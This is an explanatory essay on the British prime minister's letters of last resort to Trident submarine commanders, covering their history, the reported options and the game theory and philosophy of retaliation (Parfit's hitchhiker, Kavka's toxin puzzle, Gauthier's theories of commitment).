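# The letters of last resort: should a submarine retaliate for a state already destroyed?

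## What are the letters, and when would a commander open one?

On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom. One of a new prime minister's first duties is to write the letters of last resort by hand. There are four identical letters, one for the commander of each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Each contains the orders the commander is to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government and left nobody to give any. No commander has ever opened one. The duty is unique to Britain, according to AP's running report of the handover, *The Latest* (2026).

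Accounts differ slightly on how a prime minister writes the letters. In Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), the chief of the defence staff comes to the prime minister's office with admirals and a set of draft letters. The prime minister can use a draft or start afresh, with a shredder in the room for discarded sheets. In The London Economic's preview of Starmer's arrival in July 2024, the cabinet secretary (the most senior civil servant) and the defence chief explain what a Trident missile can do, then leave him alone with paper and envelopes. Each sealed letter goes into a safe within a safe aboard a submarine. When the prime minister changes, officials destroy the old letters without reading them.

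A new prime minister cannot immediately replace the letter on a submarine that is already at sea, so the old letter stays in force until the new one arrives. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a post on a naval blog, says Tony Blair was irritated to find in 1997 that a submarine which had sailed shortly before he took office would carry the letter of his defeated predecessor, John Major. Patrols in 2022 lasted about 130 days. Liz Truss was prime minister for 50 days that year, so she may never have had a letter at sea. Burnham probably began his term with Starmer's orders still in the safe.

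The submarines exist for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation that would do more harm than the attack is worth. A small country's bombers and land-based missiles are easy targets, and an attacker who could destroy them all at once would have little to fear. A submarine hidden in the deep ocean survives and can deliver a second strike, which is a nuclear attack launched after suffering one. The Royal Navy has kept at least one such submarine on patrol continuously since 1969. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025) repeats the government's promise to keep one there every hour of the year.

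The fullest public account by an insider comes from John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was once the ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command. Gower (2019) wrote in *United Kingdom* that a submarine on patrol carried eight missiles and at most 40 warheads, each perhaps eight to ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The current number is secret.

### What has to fail first

In ordinary circumstances the letter plays no part. Only the prime minister can order a launch. The order would normally come from a bunker under the Ministry of Defence in Whitehall, and two officers aboard the submarine, neither of them the commander, would check that it was genuine. The military has no formal vote, which Gower believes sets Britain apart from every other nuclear state.

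In a crisis, the prime minister may appoint ministers as nuclear deputies, who would take the decision if the prime minister were dead or out of reach. The idea goes back to about 1961, according to Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a blog post that draws on declassified Cabinet Office files. By the 1980s the plan was to place one deputy in Whitehall and another at the fleet's headquarters in Northwood, on the edge of London. The two sites are only a few miles apart, and an attack on one would almost certainly have included the other.

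In a period of tension, ministers and officials could also disperse around the country in what the files call PEBBLE groups. Each group was led by a senior minister and formed the nucleus of a central government. If London was destroyed, the most senior survivor among these ministers would take control of the submarines. In peacetime, officials did not tell the ministers that they had been nominated.

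The air force had a simpler answer to the same problem. If nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and no minister could be found, its commander could order the bombers to retaliate on his own responsibility. He needed that power because the bombers had to take off to survive, and they would soon run out of fuel. Submarines could wait, so ministers saw no need to give the admiral in charge of the fleet the same authority. The decision stayed with politicians, even though they might be dead by the time a submarine commander acted on it.

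### The declassified file

The best evidence of what a commander was to do next is a brief that officials prepared in June 1983, in case that month's election brought in a new prime minister. The submarines then carried Polaris missiles, which Trident later replaced. Thin Pinstriped Line quotes the brief at length, and the procedure is as follows.

1. The commander looks for one of two triggers: indications of a nuclear attack on the United Kingdom, or four hours of silence on all Polaris and other naval broadcasts.
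2. If either occurs, the commander opens a first sealed envelope. It contains instructions from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet, the admiral at Northwood, setting out the circumstances in which the commander may open a second.
3. If those circumstances hold, the commander opens the second envelope and reads the prime minister's orders.

Silence alone was enough for a commander to open the admiral's envelope, but not necessarily the prime minister's. The officials did not list the admiral's conditions, which determined whether to open the prime minister's.

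The officials explained that the arrangement was for a "bolt from the blue", a surprise attack that neither the deputies nor the PEBBLE groups survived. They admitted that this was hard to provide for, but wrote that if Britain made no provision and the Russians found out, "we do not have a deterrent which is credible in all circumstances". An attacker who could kill everyone with authority to fire could disarm the submarine without having to find it. The envelope was meant to remove that prospect, and the officials were concerned with what Moscow might learn before an attack. The lines quoted from the brief don't cover what good a launch would do afterwards.

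### What is known about Trident

No comparable document about Trident, which entered service in 1994, is public. Gower confirms that the letters continue and that a commander must first complete "a most complex and exhaustive process", which takes considerable time and has many stages that he does not name. It is unknown whether an admiral's envelope still comes first.

The four-hour rule may no longer apply. Polaris submarines were kept at high readiness to fire and had to be able to receive signals continuously. Trident submarines are at several days' notice to fire, with no targets set, and each practises continuous reception for only part of its patrol. A crew that is not always listening can hardly treat four hours without a signal as a sign that the country has been destroyed.

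The commander also cannot call home to ask. A missile submarine on patrol receives signals but sends none, because a transmission could give away its position. The commander has to infer the state of the nation from what the radio picks up. The historian Peter Hennessy wrote in 2001 that failure to pick up *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, for a few days counted as the ultimate test. Radio 4 was a plausible choice because the BBC also broadcast it on long wave, which carries much further than an ordinary FM signal. Il Post reports that it was one of the most important indicators for decades, but no publicly available official document confirms this.

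The test, if it was ever real, can no longer work in that form. Radio 4's long-wave service closed on the night of 26 June 2026, just over three weeks before Burnham took office, according to RadioToday's *Long wave ends but mast campaign begins* (2026). WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) gives the BBC's reasons as old equipment belonging to another company and a very small audience, neither of which concerns submarines. Naval Gazing suggests, only as a guess, that crews now use satellite internet instead. The reports always described Radio 4 as one signal among several, so the closure probably matters less to the navy than newspaper coverage suggested.

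Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, reported another loss in September. A relay system for Trident had failed catastrophically in mid-air, he wrote, and the Ministry of Defence would not say whether weather or sabotage was the cause. According to a summary of the story by nuclear-news (2026), the system was a tethered balloon that lifted a 1,500-metre radio antenna, and it was Britain's only emergency link for sending retaliation orders to the submarines. This is hard to reconcile with Gower's 2019 description of several transmission paths with no single point of failure, unless the balloon was a fallback to those paths. Either way, the episode shows a weakness in any test that relies on silence, because the commander would hear nothing whether the ministers were dead or only their transmitters had been destroyed.

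### The four options

Nobody outside government knows what any prime minister has written, but most reports list the same four possible orders: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. The list goes back to *The Human Button*, a BBC Radio 4 documentary broadcast in December 2008. The London Economic credits the list to Hennessy, who presented the programme. The Cabinet Office co-operated with the programme's makers. Until then, according to Gower, every part of the current arrangements had been classified.

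Reports usually list four orders but differ on what they are. For the order involving an ally, AP names the United States or Australia, while Il Post names the United States or Canada. A much-quoted *Guardian* version from 2016 lists "Put yourself under the command of the US, if it is still there" and "Go to Australia" as separate orders, along with retaliation and the commander's own judgement, and leaves out the order not to retaliate. The list looks more like a journalist's summary of a briefing than a form with four fixed options. If Il Post is right that a prime minister may discard the drafts, the letter could contain anything, including orders that depend on who attacked or who is still alive.

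In the summer of 2026, Tom Pashby, who writes a newsletter about freedom-of-information requests, tried to get the list confirmed. The Ministry of Defence replied on 16 July that it had searched its files and held nothing on the subject. It said the Cabinet Office was responsible for the letters and suggested he ask there (Pashby 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*), which he did the same day. On 17 August the Cabinet Office replied that it held the information but would not release it, citing national security (Pashby 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*).

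This is the closest thing to official confirmation that written options exist. Pashby had asked for documents showing whether the options included the four orders in the *Guardian*'s version, but a reply that such information exists does not reveal whether they did. The reply also has no bearing on the order not to retaliate, which that version omits. Earlier prime ministers' letters cannot settle the matter either, because both departments said in 2015 that they did not hold them. The

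 only remaining source is the memory of the people who wrote the letters, and they have said very little.

### Firing without a code from shore

A British submarine crew can act on the letter without a code from shore. The United States fits many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that block the weapon until someone enters a code held at a higher headquarters. British Trident has no such lock, mechanical or electronic, and Gower gives the last-resort policy as the reason. A code held on shore would be lost if the state were destroyed, while one kept on board would do little to stop the crew from launching without authority. Gower infers that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies. He does not explain how a commander cut off from all intelligence would know which of them had attacked.

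The blog Naval Gazing traces the American locks to a fear in the Kennedy and Johnson years that some unit in the field might start a war by itself. The locks require a communications network that can survive a nuclear attack, for which the Americans use three types of converted airliner, among other things. Britain has less money and, being much closer to Russia, would have less warning, so it relies on the people in the submarine. Several officers must act together to launch, and in Naval Gazing's judgement the rest of the crew would almost certainly stop a group that tried it without proper orders. That judgement seems fair, but the post discusses American weapons in general and doesn't cover the controls on American submarines.

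### How likely is it?

Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the press greatly exaggerates the letters' importance. For a commander to need one, Moscow would have had to prepare for war in secret and then destroy every major NATO capital and headquarters at once, leaving no survivors in authority and giving no warning to the intelligence services watching for such an attack. In the 1960s, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee already considered an attack without a preceding crisis unlikely. It expected any world war to grow out of a miscalculation in a time of tension, which is when the deputies take up their posts and the PEBBLE groups disperse. On this view, the letters exist to remind an adversary that retaliation is unavoidable and a new prime minister what the job involves, not because anyone needs them.

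This argument is convincing about the odds, but less convincing as a reason to think the letters unimportant, because the odds depend partly on the arrangements. The officials of 1983 were also considering an extreme case, and they argued that a known gap in the chain might make such an attack worth trying. The gap would have been widest in peacetime, when no deputy was at Northwood and no minister had left London, so the prime minister's death could have led almost directly to the opening of the safe. The government did not officially disclose the last-resort procedure until 2008, so throughout the Cold War the letters could serve as a reminder only to an adversary who had guessed they existed or whose spies had found out about them.

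## Can a secret letter make the threat believable?

The officials of 1983 wanted to be sure that somebody could still fire, which is a separate question from whether anybody would. A threat is credible to the extent that the other side believes it would be carried out, and a threat to retaliate for a country that no longer exists is hard to believe. A small game with invented numbers shows why.

The attacker first chooses whether to attack. If it does, the defender chooses whether to retaliate. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each side, with peace at zero.

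| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 10 | −100 |
| Attack, retaliation | −90 | −101 |

The defender loses nearly everything in the attack. It loses one more point if it retaliates because, as a reader of Naval Gazing notes, more fallout would make life worse for any British survivors, and for allies and neutrals too.

Backward induction means solving a game from its last move. After an attack, the defender gets −100 if it holds fire and −101 if it retaliates, so it holds fire. The attacker can foresee this, so it attacks and gets 10 instead of 0. The defender ends up with −100, but it would have stayed at 0 if the attacker had believed its threat. This is a commitment problem, which means it is difficult to benefit from a promise or threat when everyone can see that you will have no reason to carry it out later. Announcing the threat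 does not help, because a defender who meant to hold fire would make the same announcement.

Now suppose the attacker is unsure whether the submarine will retaliate and assigns retaliation a probability q. Attacking then yields 10 with probability 1 − q and −90 with probability q, for an expected payoff of 10 − 100q. If q is above 10%, this payoff is negative and the attacker does not attack.

The 10% threshold depends on the payoffs, because q has to exceed the attacker's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss. If a successful attack were worth 50 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 36%. A defender can lower the threshold by making retaliation more destructive. British planners' standard for this was the "Moscow Criterion", which required enough missiles to get through Moscow's defences and destroy the city. According to Thin Pinstriped Line, they assumed that at least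 17 Polaris warheads would get through.

### Ways to raise the odds

The political scientist Frank Zagare objects that classical deterrence theory is inconsistent because it assumes rational players but relies on a threat that a rational player would not carry out. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made a similar complaint about mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers are safe because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. He wrote that it "requires madmen to succeed", a line quoted with approval in a letter to *Inference* (2018). Introducing q does not by itself answer Zagare. If the attacker knows the defender's payoffs and knows that the defender is rational, q is zero unless something else raises it.

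Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to found the theory of threats, suggested that someone making a threat could gain by giving up the freedom to back down. A general who burns the bridge behind the army cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows this. A negotiator can get a similar effect by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, as long as the other side can see the instructions.

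The letter resembles a device of this kind, because by the time a commander opens it the prime minister is dead and cannot have second thoughts. The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, an essay from Boris Johnson's first days in office in 2019, criticises the arrangement as curiously rigid, since new information can hardly alter the orders. Rigidity would be a merit in a commitment, but a prime minister who has second thoughts before an attack can write another letter, even if it takes months to reach a submarine at sea. The letter also needs someone else to carry it out, and a dead prime minister has no hold over that person. One reader of Naval Gazing asked why a crew should obey an order not to fire when no government would be left to court-martial them. Another replied that the system works only if crews obey lawful orders that they could get away with breaking.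 That is equally true of an order to fire. Finally, Schelling's agent was useful because the enemy could see the agent's instructions, but the enemy cannot see the instructions in the letter.

Schelling also suggested the threat that leaves something to chance. A state that cannot credibly promise to start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one, through accident or loss of control, and the risk may be enough to make an opponent give way. The 10% threshold shows why a modest risk can work. Most letters do not create that kind of risk. An order to retaliate or to hold fire is settled when the envelope is sealed, so the enemy is uncertain only because it has not read the letter, and a good spy could remove that uncertainty. But if the order is "Use your own judgement", not even the prime minister knows what the commander will do, and an enemy who stole the letter would still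 have to guess.

A state could also remove the human decision altogether. Schelling thought that retaliation carried more weight when it was automatic and gave nobody a chance to reconsider. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* is an extreme example, but it fails to deter because its owners have not yet told anyone about it. The letters are not automatic in this way, because the prime minister's death leads to the opening of an envelope that may contain an order to do nothing. The Prindle Institute's comparison of the letters to a dead man's switch, a device that acts when its operator no longer can, is therefore misleading. Keeping a person in the procedure is safer in a false alarm. In January 1995, a Norwegian rocket carrying instruments to study the Northern Lights caused enough confusion in Moscow to activate the Russian president's nuclear briefcase. Nobody ordered an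 attack, but an automatic system might have launched one.

### Revenge

Revenge is a less tidy but probably better answer to Zagare. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, argue that a second strike is credible because everyone recognises the human wish to hurt those who have hurt us, whether or not it does any good. In their account, people take revenge because they expect it to feel good, not to deter anyone, and natural selection favoured that expectation because others learned to fear revenge.

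In the game, this changes the defender's payoffs. If the satisfaction of revenge is worth five points, the defender gets −96 by retaliating after an attack and −100 by not retaliating. The defender now prefers to retaliate, which reverses the result of backward induction, so the attacker does not attack. Nobody has to be irrational, at least in the game theorist's sense of failing to act on one's own preferences.

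The argument explains, as calculation alone does not, why a token force of troops in an allied country can deter an invasion it could not stop. Their deaths would give the country that sent them a motive to fight. A threat to punish an offence against strangers, such as President Obama's "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria, lacks that motive. By this reasoning, a submarine's threat to retaliate for a destroyed state should be the most credible of all, since the crew would have lost their families and their country.

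The evidence is weaker than the article's confident tone suggests. McDermott and her co-authors cite brain studies in which the prospect of retaliating activates reward centres, but they also report that in some studies most people felt worse after retaliating. They do not estimate q, the probability that a commander or prime minister would fire, which is the number that matters. Leaders have also found it hard to exploit a reputation for fury deliberately. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he had his hand on the nuclear button and was angry enough to do anything to end the war, but this does not seem to have worked.

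The British procedure is also badly suited to retaliation driven by anger. The same paper argues that revenge deters best when it is automatic and worst when people stop to deliberate. A prime minister writes the letter in peacetime, after a briefing, when there is no attacker to be angry at. The commander, who would have every reason for anger, must complete the long sequence of checks that Gower describes and then obey the prime minister's order. The paper accepts that a leader without vengeful feelings can achieve the same effect by committing the state to retaliation that is dependable, automatic and irreversible, but a sealed letter that might contain any order meets none of these conditions.

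### The letter nobody can read

Secrecy makes the letter an even odder commitment. The attacker cannot read it and decides based on its own estimate, q. If q does not depend on what the letter says, the prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence. Nobody opens the letter while deterrence holds, so its contents matter only if deterrence fails. In that case holding fire yields −100 instead of −101, so an order not to fire is never worse than an order to retaliate and is sometimes better.

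A state pays for a force that can survive a first strike so that its enemy will expect retaliation, and a secret order not to strike back leaves that expectation intact. This is a reply to another of Naval Gazing's readers, who argues that paying for such a force and then ordering it not to strike back is simply stupid, like spending a decade assembling a strip of land for a railway and then selling it off in pieces.

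The enemy can follow this reasoning too. If every prime minister has the payoffs in the table, every prime minister will write "do not retaliate". The attacker can work that out without stealing a letter, so q will fall to zero and secrecy will not make the threat credible. Making the decision before the attack does not help, because the reasons for holding fire are the same then as they are afterwards.

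Secrecy can stop the enemy from knowing which prime ministers would order retaliation. Some might do so out of anger, or because they believe that a threat once made must be kept. The next section considers whether that belief is rational. Suppose the attacker thinks the four orders on the usual list are equally likely, that only "retaliate" would lead to a launch, and that a commander who reads it would obey half the time. Then q is 12.5%, which is high enough that the attack is not worthwhile. Prime ministers who secretly ordered the submarine to hold fire would be as well protected as those who did not, because the attacker would suspect that any of them might have ordered retaliation. This is consistent with Zagare's theory. He counts a threat as credible only if the threatener would really prefer to carry it out, but he allows the other side to be uncertain about that preference.

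One published Russian description of the letters fits this picture. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, published *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026) on the day Burnham took office. The article described the letters' contents as secret and listed the usual possible orders, except the option of leaving the decision to the commander. It doesn't establish what Russia's general staff believes, but a Russian who took it at face value would put q somewhere between zero and one.

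### What an enemy can see

An order not to retaliate has no downside only if the letter's contents have no effect on q, and even a slight effect changes the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack whatever the letter says, perhaps through a mistake, and that an enemy who learned of an order to hold fire would certainly attack. With the payoffs in the table, the order to hold fire becomes the worse choice once the chance of discovery passes about one in 10,000, because discovery loses 100 points, while holding fire after an attack saves only one. A prime minister who cared about the foreign dead, and so counted retaliation as 50 points worse than holding fire, could accept a chance of discovery of up to about one in 200. The figures are invented, but they show that a prime minister who prefers not to retaliate cannot ignore even a small chance of a leak.

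The letters seem unlikely to leak. Officials destroy them unread, and even a commander who has opened one is not supposed to tell anyone what it says, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear Decisionmaking*, a short piece from Gordon Brown's time as prime minister. But a foreign intelligence service can make a fair guess at what a letter says without seeing it, by studying its author's speeches, votes, friendships and behaviour under pressure over decades.

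Public pledges are an adversary's most direct evidence of whether a prime minister would retaliate. By press accounts, Jeremy Corbyn said in 2015, soon after he became Labour leader, that he would not use nuclear weapons, while Theresa May in 2016, Liz Truss in 2022 and Keir Starmer all said they would be willing to. A yes should change the adversary's estimate of the chance of retaliation very little, because a leader who was bluffing would say the same. A no is stronger evidence, since it invites the charge of being unfit for office and only a leader who meant it would be likely to say it.

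A prime minister's general yes to using nuclear weapons also leaves the last-resort case open. A living prime minister might use one to stop a war from getting worse or to protect people who are still alive, but those reasons have mostly gone once the state is destroyed. Naval Gazing accepts that someone could coherently support the deterrent, be ready to use part of it in other circumstances, and still order the submarine to hold fire if Britain were gone. In 2019 the Prindle Institute noted that neither May nor Johnson had commented publicly on what the letters should say. It inferred from Corbyn's long support for disarmament only that he might favour not firing. James Callaghan, in office from 1976 to 1979, was the one former prime minister it found who had discussed his thinking. He indicated that he would have supported retaliation as a last resort and, if he had survived, would have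 regretted it until he died. He had left office by then, so his candour could not affect the enemy's view of his own letters, though it may have affected its view of his successors'.

Burnham does not appear to have said whether he would fire, but his record suggests he favours keeping the weapons. As an MP from 2001 to 2017 he consistently voted to renew Trident, according to Forces News. The Morning Star's *Burnham would quit anti-Trident and anti-Nato Labour front bench* reported that during the 2015 Labour leadership contest he vowed to resign from the front bench if the party advocated scrapping Trident and leaving Nato. At the end of July 2026 he announced £8.4 billion at the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard for the next stage of the Dreadnought submarines, which will replace the present ones. The Spectator's *We still know little about Andy Burnham's defence stance* (2026) points out that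 Parliament had settled the matter in 2016 and that almost any prime minister would have made the same announcement. A foreign analyst would therefore learn little from it about Burnham's letter.

### Is it mad to admit that retaliation is optional?

The American journalist Ron Rosenbaum wrote about the letters in *Slate* in January 2009, soon after the BBC documentary, and found the arrangement "profoundly shocking". Mental Floss' *The Letters of Last Resort* recounts his objection and a later radio conversation in which the presenter Ira Glass asked him whether it undermines the whole point of having nuclear weapons to publicise a secret letter that might well contain an instruction not to retaliate. The blog Thin Pinstriped Line starts from a similar premise, that deterrence requires the enemy to be certain of a response, to defend a much-mocked precaution of the early 1960s, when officials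 made sure the prime minister's driver carried enough coins to ring in from the AA's roadside telephones.

In the game, retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, though Rosenbaum would be right if it did. An attacker that learned the letter might contain an order not to retaliate could lower its estimate of the chance of retaliation from 95% to 40% and still expect to lose 30 points by attacking. The admission also has to be weighed against the gap that worried the officials of 1983. An enemy that knew of no letter might put q close to zero, and learning of one that might order retaliation would raise that estimate.

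Rosenbaum's objection is stronger in a crisis. The table assigns a value of zero to not attacking, which is reasonable in peacetime. But a government that expects war within days, and fears that the other side will strike first, might value waiting at −50. It would then attack unless 10 − 100q fell below −50, which requires q to exceed 60%. An estimate of 40% would therefore no longer deter it, though it would in peacetime.

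Glass said that you don't want your enemy to know you won't launch, and you don't want to think that you will. The locked letter, he said, lets you believe that you won't launch and that your enemy doesn't know it. That may well explain why the British are comfortable with the arrangement, but their comfort doesn't affect an attacker's estimate of whether they would retaliate. Publishing an order to retaliate wouldn't settle the enemy's doubts either, because a prime minister could publish one letter and seal a different one.

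## Is firing like paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker?

Some prime ministers may order retaliation because they believe a threat has to be kept once it is made. Philosophers often test that belief by comparing threats with promises. A standard example of a promise comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

1. A traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver in the desert, a stranger, stops.
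2. The traveller cannot pay on the spot, so he promises a large reward if the stranger drives him home.
3. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him.
4. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying. He knows he would not pay, the stranger can see it, and he spends the night in the desert.

A traveller who kept his promises even when it was against his interest would have got home and, after paying the reward, still been better off. Deciding on the spot to be honest does not help, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

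The stakes are higher in later versions. In Alignment Forum's reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst and the driver is an expert at reading faces. Another Alignment Forum entry points out that a fairly good reader of faces would be enough. Suppose the price is $1,000, the traveller values his life at $1 million, and the driver rescues everyone who would pay. Being someone who pays is then worthwhile as long as the driver leaves behind more than one in 1,000 of those who would not.

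Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises the same difficulty without a driver. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and if it detects one, the money reaches your bank in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind. But if you already plan at midnight to change your mind, you don't intend to drink, so the scanner won't detect the intention. The contract also forbids tricks such as seeing a hypnotist or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

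Kavka concluded that people cannot produce intentions on demand. An intention depends on reasons for the act, and by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. He had already made a similar point about deterrence, which rests on a conditional intention to do something if a stated event occurs. The toxin puzzle showed that the same problem arises when the intention is unconditional.

A prime minister can avoid this problem in a way that the billionaire's contract rules out. He or she can write "retaliate" without intending to fire, because somebody else will do the firing. Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, observes that people can arrange things they could not rationally intend to do themselves, for instance by building a machine or hiring a killer. But the commander who opens the letter must decide afresh whether to fire, whereas the traveller both makes the promise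 and pays the driver.

### Gauthier's argument for firing

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to retaliate after a threat has failed, even if retaliation does nothing but harm. MacIntosh reconstructs the core of his argument as two premises and a conclusion.

1. An act is rational if it has the best expected results. Forming a sincere intention to retaliate has the best expected results, because it makes an attack much less likely. So it is rational to form the intention.
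2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
3. So if the attack comes anyway, and nothing else has changed, it is rational to retaliate.

The first premise assumes that a bluff would not work. Kavka accepted something like the second premise but reasoned in the opposite direction. He argued that because retaliation is irrational, a rational person cannot simply form the intention to retaliate, however useful that intention would be. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), judged the intention and the act separately.

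MacIntosh's first reaction is that the argument sounds like wishful thinking, because it moves from "it would help if this were rational" to "this is rational". Gauthier supported that step by comparing two ways of choosing. People who adopt the most useful disposition and then act on it can make a believable threat and get a lift out of the desert, while people who judge each act by its own results can do neither. Gauthier concluded that choosing by disposition is the rational way to choose, and that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is. If he was right, firing is rational for the same reason that paying the driver is.

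### Dying for a coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit replied that a disposition can be worth acquiring and still be irrational to act on. He imagined two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide an intention. One has a bomb and has made herself into someone who always carries out her threats, so that she can keep the other as a slave. He escapes by making himself into someone who ignores all threats, which leaves her with no reason to make any. Then she forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Although it was rational for him to become someone who ignores threats, it would be absurd for him to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

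Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational, but he later moved away from this view. Parfit sets out three principles that Gauthier held or might adopt instead, and they imply different answers for the traveller and the commander.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | Traveller, once home | Commander, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| there was good reason to acquire it | Pay | Fire |
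| there is still good reason to think that acquiring it made things better overall | Pay | Fire only if the threat's past benefits outweigh the cost of firing |
| there is good reason to think that having it is making things better now | Don't pay | Don't fire |

Parfit changed the island story to test the middle principle, which looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. His disposition has done him more good than harm overall, so by the middle principle he should refuse the coconut and die within sight of his rescuers. The last principle avoids this result, but it also lets the traveller cheat the driver, because being trustworthy no longer benefits the traveller once he is home.

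In Parfit's other example, which he took from Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats stop working on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Gauthier answered that this behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber saw the man take the drug and knew what it did, so the behaviour achieved nothing. It still comes from a useful state of mind, so Gauthier would still have to call it rational.

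Gauthier had also argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence must accept the acts it requires. Parfit denied that the policy requires retaliation, since the intention to retaliate protects the country, and if it works nobody retaliates. Gauthier's deterrer carries out her failed threat because her prospects had depended on her willingness to do so. "But why should she remain faithful now?" Parfit asked. This good question also applies to the traveller. Parfit denied only that the usefulness of being trustworthy is a reason to keep a promise against one's interests. He allowed that there may be other reasons.

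### The payment comes after success

Gauthier eventually stopped defending nuclear retaliation but continued to defend keeping promises. His new test, proposed in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), is that it is rational to keep a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made one. A farmer whose neighbour has helped with his harvest should help in return, even if he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, because without the promise he would have harvested alone. The winner of Kavka's million should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

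A failed threat does not pass this test. The traveller pays after his commitment has worked, while the commander fires only after the threat has failed. Suppose an attack on Britain kills 60 million people and retaliation would kill 30 million more.

| | Traveller, once home | Commander, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the commitment | Alive, $1,000 poorer | 90 million dead |
| Breaks the commitment | Alive, $1,000 kept | 60 million dead |
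| If nobody had made the commitment | Dead in the desert | At most 60 million dead |

In both cases, breaking the commitment gives a better result at the time. The cases differ in what the commitment has achieved by then. The traveller who pays has got his life in exchange for $1,000, and he would make the same bargain again. The commander who fires kills 30 million people for a threat that has already failed to prevent the attack. A promise like the traveller's has to be kept every time it succeeds, whereas a threat has to be carried out only if it fails.

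The new test was too strict even for promises. Gauthier imagined a farmer who would get 5 for certain by working alone. Exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he should want it. But if he is unlucky, he will be worse off than if he had promised nothing, so by the test he should then break his word. His neighbour can foresee this and will not help him.

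Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to a whole policy. A firm that always retaliates when a rival cuts prices may lose money on one price war and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. But he ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if they failed and had to be carried out. He argued that no benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for that disaster, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat.

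The submarine's threat may not fall on the wrong side of this line. When the commander opens the letter, the disaster has already happened, and firing makes it little worse for Britain. If the deterrent had prevented an attack decades earlier, Britain might have done better with it than without it, even counting the final salvo. Firing could then be rational by Gauthier's test. Parfit's threat-ignorer, who refuses to hand over a coconut because his disposition once saved his life, is a good reason to distrust that conclusion, which is also much harder to reach if the 30 million dead abroad count as part of the disaster.

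MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories works. Once the driver has brought the traveller home, the traveller's most useful disposition is to keep his money, just as the commander's is to hold fire once the attack has happened. By Gauthier's own reasoning, both should then change their dispositions, and since others can foresee this, they won't believe the promise or the threat. MacIntosh adds that the 1994 theory protects people from the unlikely disaster of having to carry out a failed threat by exposing them to the likely disaster of an attack that a threat would have prevented.

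His own solution is that people should change what they want. If you came to want to punish an attacker, you could sincerely intend to retaliate, and firing would no longer go against your wishes. This resembles the desire for revenge that changed the payoffs in the attack game, except that here a person adopts the desire on purpose. The solution may be coherent, but it suits the letters badly because a letter cannot give the commander new desires. A prime minister trying to save lives would have to hope that the commander already wanted to kill people in retaliation.

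### Judging the rule instead of the act

Policy evaluation means judging an act by the results one would expect, before knowing the outcome, from the general rule that produces it. Someone who reasons this way does not check afterwards whether the commitment worked, so the failure of the threat does not settle whether to fire.

The best-known theory along these lines is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out in 2017. They treat a choice as the output of a procedure that other people may already have worked through to predict it, and they recommend the output that gives the best results overall. The driver's prediction in the desert and the traveller's decision at home both depend on the same procedure. If its output is "pay", the traveller gets his lift. Causal decision theory considers only an act's future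 effects, and a traveller who follows it "dies in the desert", as the Alignment Forum puts it.

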